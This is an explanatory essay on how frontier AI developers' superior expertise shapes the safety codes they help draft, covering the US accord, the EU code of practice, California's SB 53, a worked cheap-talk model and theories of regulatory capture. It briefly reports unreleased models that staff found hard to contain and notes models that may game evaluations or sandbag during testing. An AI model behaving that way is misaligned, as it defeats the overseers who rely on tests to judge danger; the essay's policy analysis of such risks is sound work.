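# Expertise asymmetry when frontier AI developers help write their own safety rules

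## What do AI developers know that rule-writers do not?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Legislators and officials in the European Union and the United States have been writing safety rules for these companies, usually with the companies' participation. The companies also tend to know more about the models than the officials and outside experts they deal with. Some observers think workable rules are impossible without the companies' help, while others think this help leads to the industry drafting its own obligations.

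A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, called a "model provider" in EU texts. A safety code is a written set of safety duties for these developers, whatever its legal force. Expertise asymmetry is the gap between developers and the people who write or judge their rules, both in technical knowledge and in the means of producing it. The means matter as much as the knowledge, because an official who has read every published paper may still have no way to test a model.

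### Four forms of safety code

The lightest form is a pledge, such as the White House accord that six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

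A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The European Commission published the EU code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Those duties are mandatory, and developers can choose to sign the code and use it to meet them. The code covers documentation and copyright. For models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, it also covers evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and incident reporting.

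Standards bodies write technical standards, and company engineers commonly sit on their committees. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). Each developer writes its own framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them, so developers supply much of the detail even under a statute. A pledge can also become a statute later. The White House accord raises the possibility of codifying its steps in law, which gives companies a reason to care about its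 wording even though it doesn't yet bind anyone.

### What developers have

#### Unpublished facts

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests. They keep much of this private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Some of the reasons, such as intellectual property and security, are legitimate.

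AI developers sometimes know about models that rule-writers have not seen. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Her account of the containment problems rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The existence of stronger internal models is easier to confirm, because an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who drafted a rule that month based on experience with public products was relying on weaker models than the ones that most worried the developers' own staff.

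Regulators can learn about AI products on the market from user complaints, outside research and press coverage, but internal systems generate none of these. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Regulators need this information to oversee the systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, but they call for summaries of the risks, not the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing.

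#### Practical skill

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from Collins and Evans, who study expertise. "Interactional" expertise lets a regulator hold a credible conversation with developers, while "contributory" expertise is the ability to build the systems. AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which the paper argues becomes inadequate as models become able to game evaluations and conceal what they can do.

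In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Each decision depended on the testers' skill in judging whether they had pushed the model hard enough and whether it was underperforming because it was being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. An outsider could follow the published reasoning, but redoing it would take people who had run such tests before.

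Developers are also missing some of the knowledge that rule-writers lack. They cannot always predict what a new model will do, and nobody can yet give a quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harm. When a company tells a drafter that something cannot be measured, it may be sharing inside knowledge or just reporting the state of the science, and the drafter often has no easy way to tell which.

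#### Computing power and model access

Outsiders need access to a developer's model to check a claim that its safeguards hold, and they may need to train another model to check a claim that a training method is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so almost no one can afford independent replication. Governments that want to test models before release have mostly had to ask developers for access. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

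Court cases show most clearly what happens when one side controls the other's access to evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines litigation over AI and older automated systems and lists seven things that one party has and the other lacks: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. One of its cases concerns FST, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a defendant. An audit of the source code found that FST left out weakly informative genetic markers, an undocumented design choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a judge had ordered its release. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings over a similar program, TrueAllele. Claimants had to justify their requests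 with facts they could only have learned from the disclosure itself.

Cen and colleagues add that different kinds of access can partly substitute for one another. Good documentation, together with enough computing power to run systematic tests, makes up for some of the limits on access to the model, so a rule-writer who cannot get the model may still learn most of what they need to know.

#### Staff to follow every meeting

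Having more policy staff is an advantage that has little to do with science. Between July and December 2025, the EU published its code, California and New York enacted their statutes, and Congress received a bill for federal risk evaluations. A company with policy staff in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington could work on all four, while a university group or a small charity probably had to choose among them. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes the same problem in US environmental rulemaking, where groups with less funding lacked the time, money or expertise to keep reading as the record grew longer and more technical.

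However, attendance can reflect access to government as well as capacity. On 4 August 2026, several large technology companies travelled to Washington to review a draft framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to make the framework public. The companies were there because the government had chosen to show them the draft, so a charity could not have joined the review by hiring more staff.

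### What outsiders know better

Rule-writers know more than developers about several subjects, most obviously law. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) looked at regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The people building the systems found many of the AI Act's requirements hard to interpret, and some lacked the expertise to assess their own product beyond immediate performance figures. National authorities had limited technical expertise or none, depending on the country. The finding probably applies less to frontier developers, who can afford large legal departments, than to the smaller firms that sandboxes usually serve.

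Developers also have limited knowledge of how their products affect users and third parties. Usage logs show them conversations but not what happens afterwards, and the person shown in a fabricated intimate image may never have used the product. Laboratory scores do not supply the missing information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark results stayed about the same. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and give less attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. People who work with victims of those harms would probably be the first to notice this gap.

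Experience of regulating other dangerous industries is also relevant. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk, which AI safety frameworks typically lack. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States, and several other technology executives praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because nearly a century of securities law underpins it and a government agency supervises it. Their objection challenges the central idea of the proposal and requires no knowledge of AI.

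Governments' record fits this division of knowledge. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares national preparations, finds the assessed countries most advanced in institutions and organisation, and less advanced in technical safety, evaluation and verification.

### Why a knowledge gap does not prove capture

Expertise asymmetry differs from regulatory capture, although critics of industry involvement often go straight from one to a charge of the other. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Developers can therefore start with more expertise than rule-writers without having captured regulation. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to show three things: a model of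 the public interest that others could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss require strong proof of regulatory capture because the evidence in this field has often been thin. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested man expected. A leaked lobbying email about an AI bill has the same weakness, because it shows what the sender wanted but is little evidence of what the lobbying achieved.

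Nor is it enough that the industry benefited. Suppose a draft code requires a benchmark test, a developer explains that the test does not measure the danger in question, and the drafters remove it. The developer saves money, but the code may also be better, since many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. To an outsider, this looks exactly like a company talking its way out of a duty.

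Developers with similar knowledge also give opposite advice. While Hassabis was proposing his regulator, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Technical knowledge can hardly explain both positions, so interest and political outlook must also influence the advice. A weak code may also have causes other than a knowledge gap. On the day of the White House accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. That preference would explain voluntary terms even if his officials had understood the models perfectly.

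Information capture is a narrower idea, and it is easier to establish in one respect because it requires no intent. Wagner uses the term for the control a party gains over a regulatory decision through the sheer volume or complexity of what it submits. This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist. But her account concerns US agency rulemaking, where the law obliges the agency to consider everything it receives. A negotiated pledge carries no such obligation, so the idea does not transfer to every form of safety code. Even in rulemaking, a large volume of submissions is not enough to show information capture unless it determined some part of the outcome.

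Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers' ignorance and the likelihood of capture are two reasons to write very few technology-specific rules and leave most problems to general law and the courts. Carpenter and Moss do not accept that capture is generally a reason to avoid rules. They call capture "weak" when industry influence makes a rule worse but still leaves the public better off than with no rule, and they suspect that this is the common case. If they are right, evidence that developers had skewed a safety code in their favor would be a reason to repair it, and a reason to replace or drop it only if the capture were "strong".

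## How can knowing more change what a rule says?

Officials who know less than a developer can ask it for advice, though they usually know it has a stake in the answer. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard economic model of this situation, in which a well-informed adviser and a decision-maker want somewhat different things. The adviser cannot offer money, walk away or refuse to sign, so any influence it has comes from knowing more. This makes the model a useful baseline for judging influence over a real safety code.

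### How much of the advice can an official believe?

Suppose an official is writing a safety duty that applies only to models above some threshold of capability. The right threshold lies between 0 and 1, and the official considers every value equally likely. The developer knows the right value but wants the threshold set higher by an amount b, so that fewer of its models fall under the duty. The official knows the size of this bias. Both sides dislike large errors much more than small ones, so each side's loss is the square of the error.

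If the developer wants a threshold 0.05 above the right one (b = 0.05) and the official believes every figure, a developer that knows the right threshold is 0.40 will say 0.45. An official who expects this will subtract 0.05, so the developer will say 0.50, and the official will have to subtract more. As a result, the official can't learn the right threshold from an exact figure.

Vaguer advice can still be credible. With this bias, the most a developer can credibly tell the official is whether the threshold should be low (below 0.133), medium (0.133 to 0.467) or high (above 0.467). The official then picks the middle of that band, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. A developer that knows the right value is 0.40 wants 0.45, and it gets closer to that by truthfully saying "medium", which leads to 0.300, than by saying "high", which leads to 0.733.

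The cut-offs fall where the developer has no preference between two neighbouring messages. At 0.467 it wants 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. For this to hold at every cut-off, each band must be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here, so the three widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. A fourth band would not fit, because the upper three alone would need a combined width of at least 1.2 and the full range is only 1.

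The bands are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so the official learns most when the developer concedes that the threshold should be low. A developer that asks for a high threshold might be right, but the official learns much less from that request.

Without advice, the official would choose 0.5 and the expected squared error would be 0.083. The three messages reduce it to 0.016, so even a biased adviser removes about four-fifths of the error. The benefit shrinks as interests diverge. In the two-message case, which a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through, the single cut-off is at 1/2 − 2b. The cut-off reaches zero when b is 0.25, and from that point on the developer would say "high" whatever it knew, so the official learns nothing by asking.

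| Developer's bias (b) | Distinct messages | Error with advice | Error if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The official allows for the developer's bias, so the thresholds come out too low about as much as too high, and the bias does not make the rule more lenient on average. The official sets 0.30 when the right value is 0.40, which is stricter than either side wants, and 0.733 when the right value is 0.50, which is more lenient than either side wants. The developer's own expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the official could trust its exact figures, so the developer has some reason to make its claims checkable.

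If a real safety code consistently favours developers, a knowledge gap alone does not explain it, at least when the officials were wary. The officials may have underestimated the bias or let the developers decide, or the developers may have had some other power over them.

### Letting the developer decide, or asking someone else

The official could also let the developer set the threshold. The developer would always set it 0.05 too high, for a squared error of 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of the error with advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, delegation becomes worse than deciding without advice only when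 b exceeds about 0.289. When b is between 0.25 and 0.289, the official would learn nothing from the developer's advice but would still do better by letting it decide.

California's SB 53 delegates in this sense by leaving each developer to write its own safety framework. The model offers some support for that choice, but under delegation, unlike under advice, every threshold is too high by the same amount, which favors the developer. This resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The support for delegation also depends on counting lenient and strict errors equally. The case is weaker if a threshold that is slightly too high could let a very dangerous AI model go untested.

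Officials often let companies write the details of a rule but keep a right to reject the result. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a reason to doubt the arrangement, although a veto in politics also serves purposes that are not in Dessein's model, such as letting voters hold someone responsible.

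Fully informed independent staff would bring the error to zero, but staff who know less than the developer can still be very useful. If their estimates typically miss the right value by less than about 0.126, the official does better relying on them alone than on the developer's advice. They have to miss by less than 0.05 to do better than delegation. How much expertise the staff need therefore depends on how biased the developer is, and a government with a strongly biased adviser can gain a lot from moderately good staff.

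An easier option is to ask a second outsider. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed, and a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. Twenty companies that all want a higher threshold may therefore tell an official little more than one of them would, while a single well-informed opponent could add a great deal.

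In Krishna and Morgan's model, however, both experts know the truth. A charity that wants strict rules has the opposing interest but usually lacks internal test results, so it cannot serve very well as the second expert. A rival developer might be able to, on questions where the two companies' interests differ.

### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser can lie without penalty, and nobody can check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) contrasts this with research that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. If a developer in that setting runs a test and withholds the result, an official can assume that the result was unfavorable, so the developer has a reason to disclose all but the worst results. But the official can draw this inference only after learning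 that the test took place. Kwon and Casper found that regulators often do not know which internal systems exist, let alone which tests companies have run on them.

The example also covers only one conversation, whereas developers advise on one rule after another. If officials catch a company exaggerating, they may discount what it says for years, which should encourage honesty. But concern for reputation can also make advice less informative, because an adviser who wants to look competent may tell officials what they already expect to hear.

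A real safety code contains dozens of duties, which changes what a developer can credibly say. A company that would like to weaken every duty is not very believable when it calls one excessive. It is more believable when it ranks two duties by how much safety they provide, because ranking one higher means ranking the other lower. A long list also makes it easier to trade one duty for another, and such trades have more to do with bargaining than with knowledge.

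The model also assumes that the developer knows the right answer. Nobody knows the right capability threshold for a safety duty, and the developer's own estimate may be poor. Delegation would then introduce error from the developer's mistakes as well as its bias. The case for delegating to a developer because of its expertise therefore depends on how much it knows about the particular question.

### When officials have too much to read

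Wagner's theory of information capture starts with officials who have more information than they can use, whereas the official in Crawford and Sobel's model has too little.

Wagner traces this to the incentives in US administrative law. A company that may challenge a rule in court must first raise its objections in detail, so its lawyers submit everything that could matter. The agency expects a lawsuit and responds with long technical justifications of its own. The record grows and takes more work to read, but the people who make it longer do almost none of that work. Wagner calls the absence of any limit "filter failure".

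The poorly funded groups that stop trying to follow the record tend to be the ones whose interests oppose the industry's, and in Krishna and Morgan's model these are the advisers worth consulting. An official can therefore end up with far more documents but less usable information than at the start.

Wagner's theory of information capture describes a real hazard, but there is little sign so far that it explains US AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to such capture in this field. It could still happen where there is no public record, such as in a working group that receives a long technical annex two days before a meeting.

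Nolan McCarty, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argues that an agency with little capacity has to rely on the regulated firm to understand a complex field, so its policy tends to move towards what the firm wants even if its officials have no sympathy for the industry. Legislators who expect this may prefer not to regulate at all. Dickinson similarly observes that agencies often lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to the industry's own experts.

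McCarty's argument means that an agency regulating AI could become easier to influence just by falling behind as models become harder to understand, even if its staff and the lobbying it faces don't change.

### Who decides what the question is?

In all of these models, an official already has a question, such as where to set a threshold, and the developer answers it. Companies can have a larger effect earlier, by influencing whether the rule uses a threshold at all.

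For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people who follow US AI policy, asking how companies influence it. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, four of them in Europe or the UK. The researchers contacted no one then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of influence mechanisms, invited additions and asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy.

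| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting as stressing or playing down particular perspectives or data, setting priorities, or framing a problem in ways that favor the industry. They define information management as sharing information selectively, withholding it, or giving misleading information. Interviewees' examples of information management included how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and companies not disclosing what was in their training data.

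A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military understands better and can produce more easily than anyone else. An official may win some of these arguments and still lose because they accepted that the dispute is about statistics. A UK think-tank expert added that technical framing excludes other people with a stake in the decision, since it turns a political question into one for specialists.

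Another interviewee said perceived industry consensus was the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create the impression of consensus, and larger companies may have more control over what the associations say. If Krishna and Morgan are right, officials should give such a consensus little extra weight, because advisers who share a bias add little information to what one of them would provide alone.

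These counts measure how often well-placed observers named a channel, not how much it changed a rule. The sample was small and not random, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before the EU code was drafted and before California and New York passed their laws. The ranking is still informative, because two of the four channels experts named most often work through information, while donations rank much lower. Information overload, Wagner's mechanism, came up only once.

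Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at the time, though many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the danger Dickinson emphasises. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic and see a growing threat to the rule of law. They mapped 27 mechanisms using 100 news articles. News coverage is a good source for conspicuous lobbying, but it probably misses most of the technical advice that changes a definition in an annex.

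In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how a technical argument can change the kind of rule under discussion. Of the six technologies they cover, evaluations bear most directly on safety codes. These are the tests developers use to judge what a model can do and whether it is dangerous. In their safety frameworks, companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has crossed a danger threshold, which supports leaving the matter to the frameworks. In policy debates, the same companies call the science of evaluation "nascent", which supports waiting before passing binding rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he wrote in 2024 about SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Both descriptions favor voluntary commitments, and further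 research, some of it funded by industry, keeps both plausible.

Yew and Judge show that a true statement about the state of knowledge can serve a company's interests, and that an official has to judge separately whether the policy conclusion follows. The science is young by most accounts, including those of independent experts, but that might equally justify wider safety margins or a duty to give outsiders access. Yew and Judge do not argue that evaluations fail to work, and the two descriptions may both be true, since a test can be good enough to justify extra caution inside a company and still be too unreliable as a basis for fines.

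They also describe how Google, responding to an early draft of the EU AI Act, asked legislators to make clear that open-source software was outside the Act's scope, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts many open-source systems. Google's argument may have influenced that outcome, but the sequence of events does not show that it was the cause.

Metcalf (2025), whom Dickinson cites, raises the problem of capture for AI safety regulation in general. The concern is awkward for people who want strong safety rules, because the specialists they would rely on to write them often work, or used to work, for the developers.

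### The case for asking developers anyway

The model is a strong argument for consultation. Advice from a moderately biased developer removed four-fifths of the official's error, so an official who ignored it because of the bias would have written a much worse rule. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, but they still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators better visibility and technical expertise.

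Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of what can go wrong when a rule's technical assumption stops being true. Several rules and bills defined the most advanced models by features such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers then began to build "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. According to Ball, many of the older thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. An engineer who knew about this work could have warned the drafters, but only by revealing that the company's next model would fall outside the rule.

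Ball also lists safety tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests and giving models to the government for testing before release. A duty written without regard to how these tasks work may produce paperwork but little safety. Ball favors private oversight bodies over a central regulator, but this risk applies to any kind of rule.

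Companies can also have an honest interest in well-drafted rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies pay for technical staff in government because badly designed rules are bad for business. The former congressional staffer said that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That could be because experts prevent mistakes or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them.

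Much of the disagreement depends on how large the bias is on a particular question. Developers and the public probably want nearly the same thing when the question is whether a test measures what it should, but they may want very different things when it is who must run the test, who sees the result and what happens after a failure. Officials can therefore take a company's advice on measurement fairly seriously and still discount its advice on penalties.

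### Telling knowledge from bargaining power

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture is hard to meet for AI, partly because it requires a testable model of the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees differed on much of the rest. One practical way around this is to take the purpose the drafters wrote into the code and ask whether a changed clause serves it less well. Critics can then dispute the answer with evidence.

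Showing that a rule shifted away from the public interest requires comparing its final text with what well-informed officials would have written. A difference from an early draft does not prove such a shift, because the draft may have been wrong. Tran and colleagues also cite Carpenter's warning that the fact that a rule matches one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

Even when an agency cites a company's argument in its official reasons for a rule, the argument may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

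If the industry did cause a change, it may have persuaded the drafters with its knowledge, or its bargaining power may have left them little choice. Bargaining power here means the ability to make the drafters worse off, for example by refusing to sign a code or withholding a product from a market. Knowledge and bargaining power leave somewhat different traces in a drafting record.

| What to look at | Suggests knowledge | Suggests bargaining power |
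|---|---|---|
| The reason given | A test result, calculation or error that an outsider can check | A warning about signing, investment or market access, or no reason at all |
| Who supports the change | Independent experts, or developers with opposed interests | Only companies that would save money from it |
| Direction of a company's successful requests | Some make its own duties stricter or more costly | Nearly all reduce its costs |
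| Type of clause | Definitions, measurements and test methods | Scope, deadlines, publication and penalties |
| Timing | Soon after new evidence reaches the drafters | Just before signature, or after a threat to stay out |
| Effect of independent checking | Officials reverse the change if the technical claim fails | The change stays even after the claim fails |

The last of these is the best evidence, because it separates the technical claim from the company's power. If officials can run the test themselves, the company should lose any influence that depended on their ignorance, but a threat to refuse to sign would work just as well. This evidence is also the rarest, since officials need the means to check. Timing is much weaker evidence, because companies and charities alike often send their most careful technical comments just before a deadline.

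The two kinds of influence can also combine. A developer might bargain with its knowledge by offering access to its test results in return for softer wording. Or it might say that it can't sign because a duty is technically impossible. Officials who can't check that claim have to decide whether it is an engineering fact or a negotiating position, and giving way looks the same in either case. Money and access also affect which arguments officials hear, without making those arguments any more or less correct.

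In the earlier example, drafters remove a benchmark test after a developer objects to it. Knowledge is the more likely explanation if a university group and a rival company raise the same objection and the drafters replace the test with a more demanding one. Bargaining power becomes a more likely explanation if the drafters delete the test in the week that signatures are due and put nothing in its place, even if the developer was right about the benchmark.

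## Who had access to the drafters of the EU code?

Thirteen unpaid independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU code between September 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand people could send them comments. A few dozen model providers, whose duties the code sets out, could also discuss the drafts with them in closed workshops. A company could use these workshops to explain why a test doesn't work or to hint that it might not sign the code.

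### The role Article 56 gives providers

The legal basis for the drafting was Article 56 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 56*). It allows the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, to invite all providers of those models "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and other companies "may support the process". The AI Office must also aim for a code that takes account of all interested parties, including people affected by the models. Providers therefore had a stronger legal claim to a place in the drafting than anyone else outside government. But the article does not require private meetings with them, and the AI Office was free to offer similar meetings to others.

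Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed a code of practice for these models. Negotiators added the idea to the Act during the final talks in late 2023, which left no public record. It apparently came from a paper in which the French, German and Italian governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead of untested legal norms. Before drafting began, then, legislators had already decided that providers would help write the code and could decline to sign it. That decision may have given providers more influence than any single workshop did.

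Article 56 also set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. A provider that disliked the drafts had to consider that the Commission's own rules might be stricter.

### From the call to the final text

The European AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and an invitation to apply. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing systemic risks, one on reducing those risks, and one on companies' internal risk management. Participants could join as many groups as they liked, which favoured organisations with enough staff to attend all four. In each round, the experts chairing the groups were to circulate a draft, discuss it online and take written comments for two weeks.

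| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation open |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, online |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages, with comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| Mid to late January 2025 | Working groups, then provider workshops, then a plenary |
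| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| Week of 24 March 2025 | Fourth set of provider workshops, then a plenary |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code, more than two months after the legal deadline |

Providers were involved early. Anyone could answer the consultation, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names only one meeting, the provider workshop, as a basis for the first draft. A meeting held before any text exists is a good opportunity for the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

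Even if the October workshop shaped the first draft, developers were not satisfied with the result. Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on a technology-policy blog that argued the developers' side, complained that the draft revived measures legislators had already rejected, including mandatory third-party assessment.

The same post called the comment period far too short. It gave the period for the first draft as ten days, probably counting only working days, since the official dates allow two weeks. It also expressed doubt that the experts could take account of hundreds of responses before the next draft. The Commission holds about 354 responses to its feedback form on the first draft, and the experts published the second draft three weeks after comments closed. They would have had to get through about 17 responses a day, weekends included, while rewriting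 the text.

Responses to the general form then fell to about 229 for the second draft and 158 for the third. Some comments had moved to separate forms for the working groups, but responses to the form on risk assessment also fell, from about 150 to 107. Wagner's theory of information capture would predict a decline like this, with poorly funded groups giving up first. But the totals don't show who stopped responding, and some companies may have come to rely on the workshops instead.

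### One thousand people, four hundred organisations

Published counts of the participants differ because some cover people and others cover organisations. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening session. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, reports nearly 400 approved organisations. Some organisations had more than one person following the process, and academics took part as individuals, not on behalf of their universities.

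Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a third figure, more than 1,400 stakeholders. That is close to the sum of the 1,000 participants and the 427 submissions to the consultation, which may be a coincidence.

Arguments about balance depend partly on whether participants or organisations are counted. The Disruptive Competition Project put developers at only 4% of about 1,000 participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers on the reported invitation list for the workshops, which implies a list of slightly more than 30 companies. The listed companies would be about 8% of the approved organisations.

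The entry rules also differed by group. A provider with no business in the EU could take part if it showed that it was taking genuine steps to enter the market. A civil society organisation had to be present in the EU already and represent a wider group with a stake in the code. Independent experts needed no link to the EU. An American developer planning a European launch could therefore join, but an American charity with no EU presence could take part only through staff who qualified as independent experts. The AI Office encouraged individual rightsholders, such as authors, to work through an association.

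### What providers could do that others could not

| Form of access | Providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Working groups and plenaries | Yes | Yes |
| Workshop with the chairs before the first draft | Yes | No |
| Workshops with the chairs in later rounds | In every round | One for civil society, after the third draft |
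| Separate meeting with a chair | On request | On request |
| Signing the finished code | Yes | No |

The chairs led the provider workshops and asked questions, some of them based on the companies' consultation responses. A company could explain an objection and the chairs could press it for details, which is a much better way to learn how a model works than reading a form.

Most other participants had no comparable access. Corporate Europe Observatory describes working-group meetings and plenaries for which people submitted questions beforehand on Slido, a polling platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. In its call, the AI Office had said that participants could comment during the meetings, but they could not unmute themselves or write comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation that followed the drafting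 closely, said they could react to speakers only with emojis. Some people could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about.

Voting is a reasonable way to handle a thousand people, but it favours questions that many of them share. A question from a specialist who has found a flaw in one test method will rarely reach the top ten. So the drafters could easily miss the one well-informed opponent they most needed to hear, according to Krishna and Morgan's reasoning.

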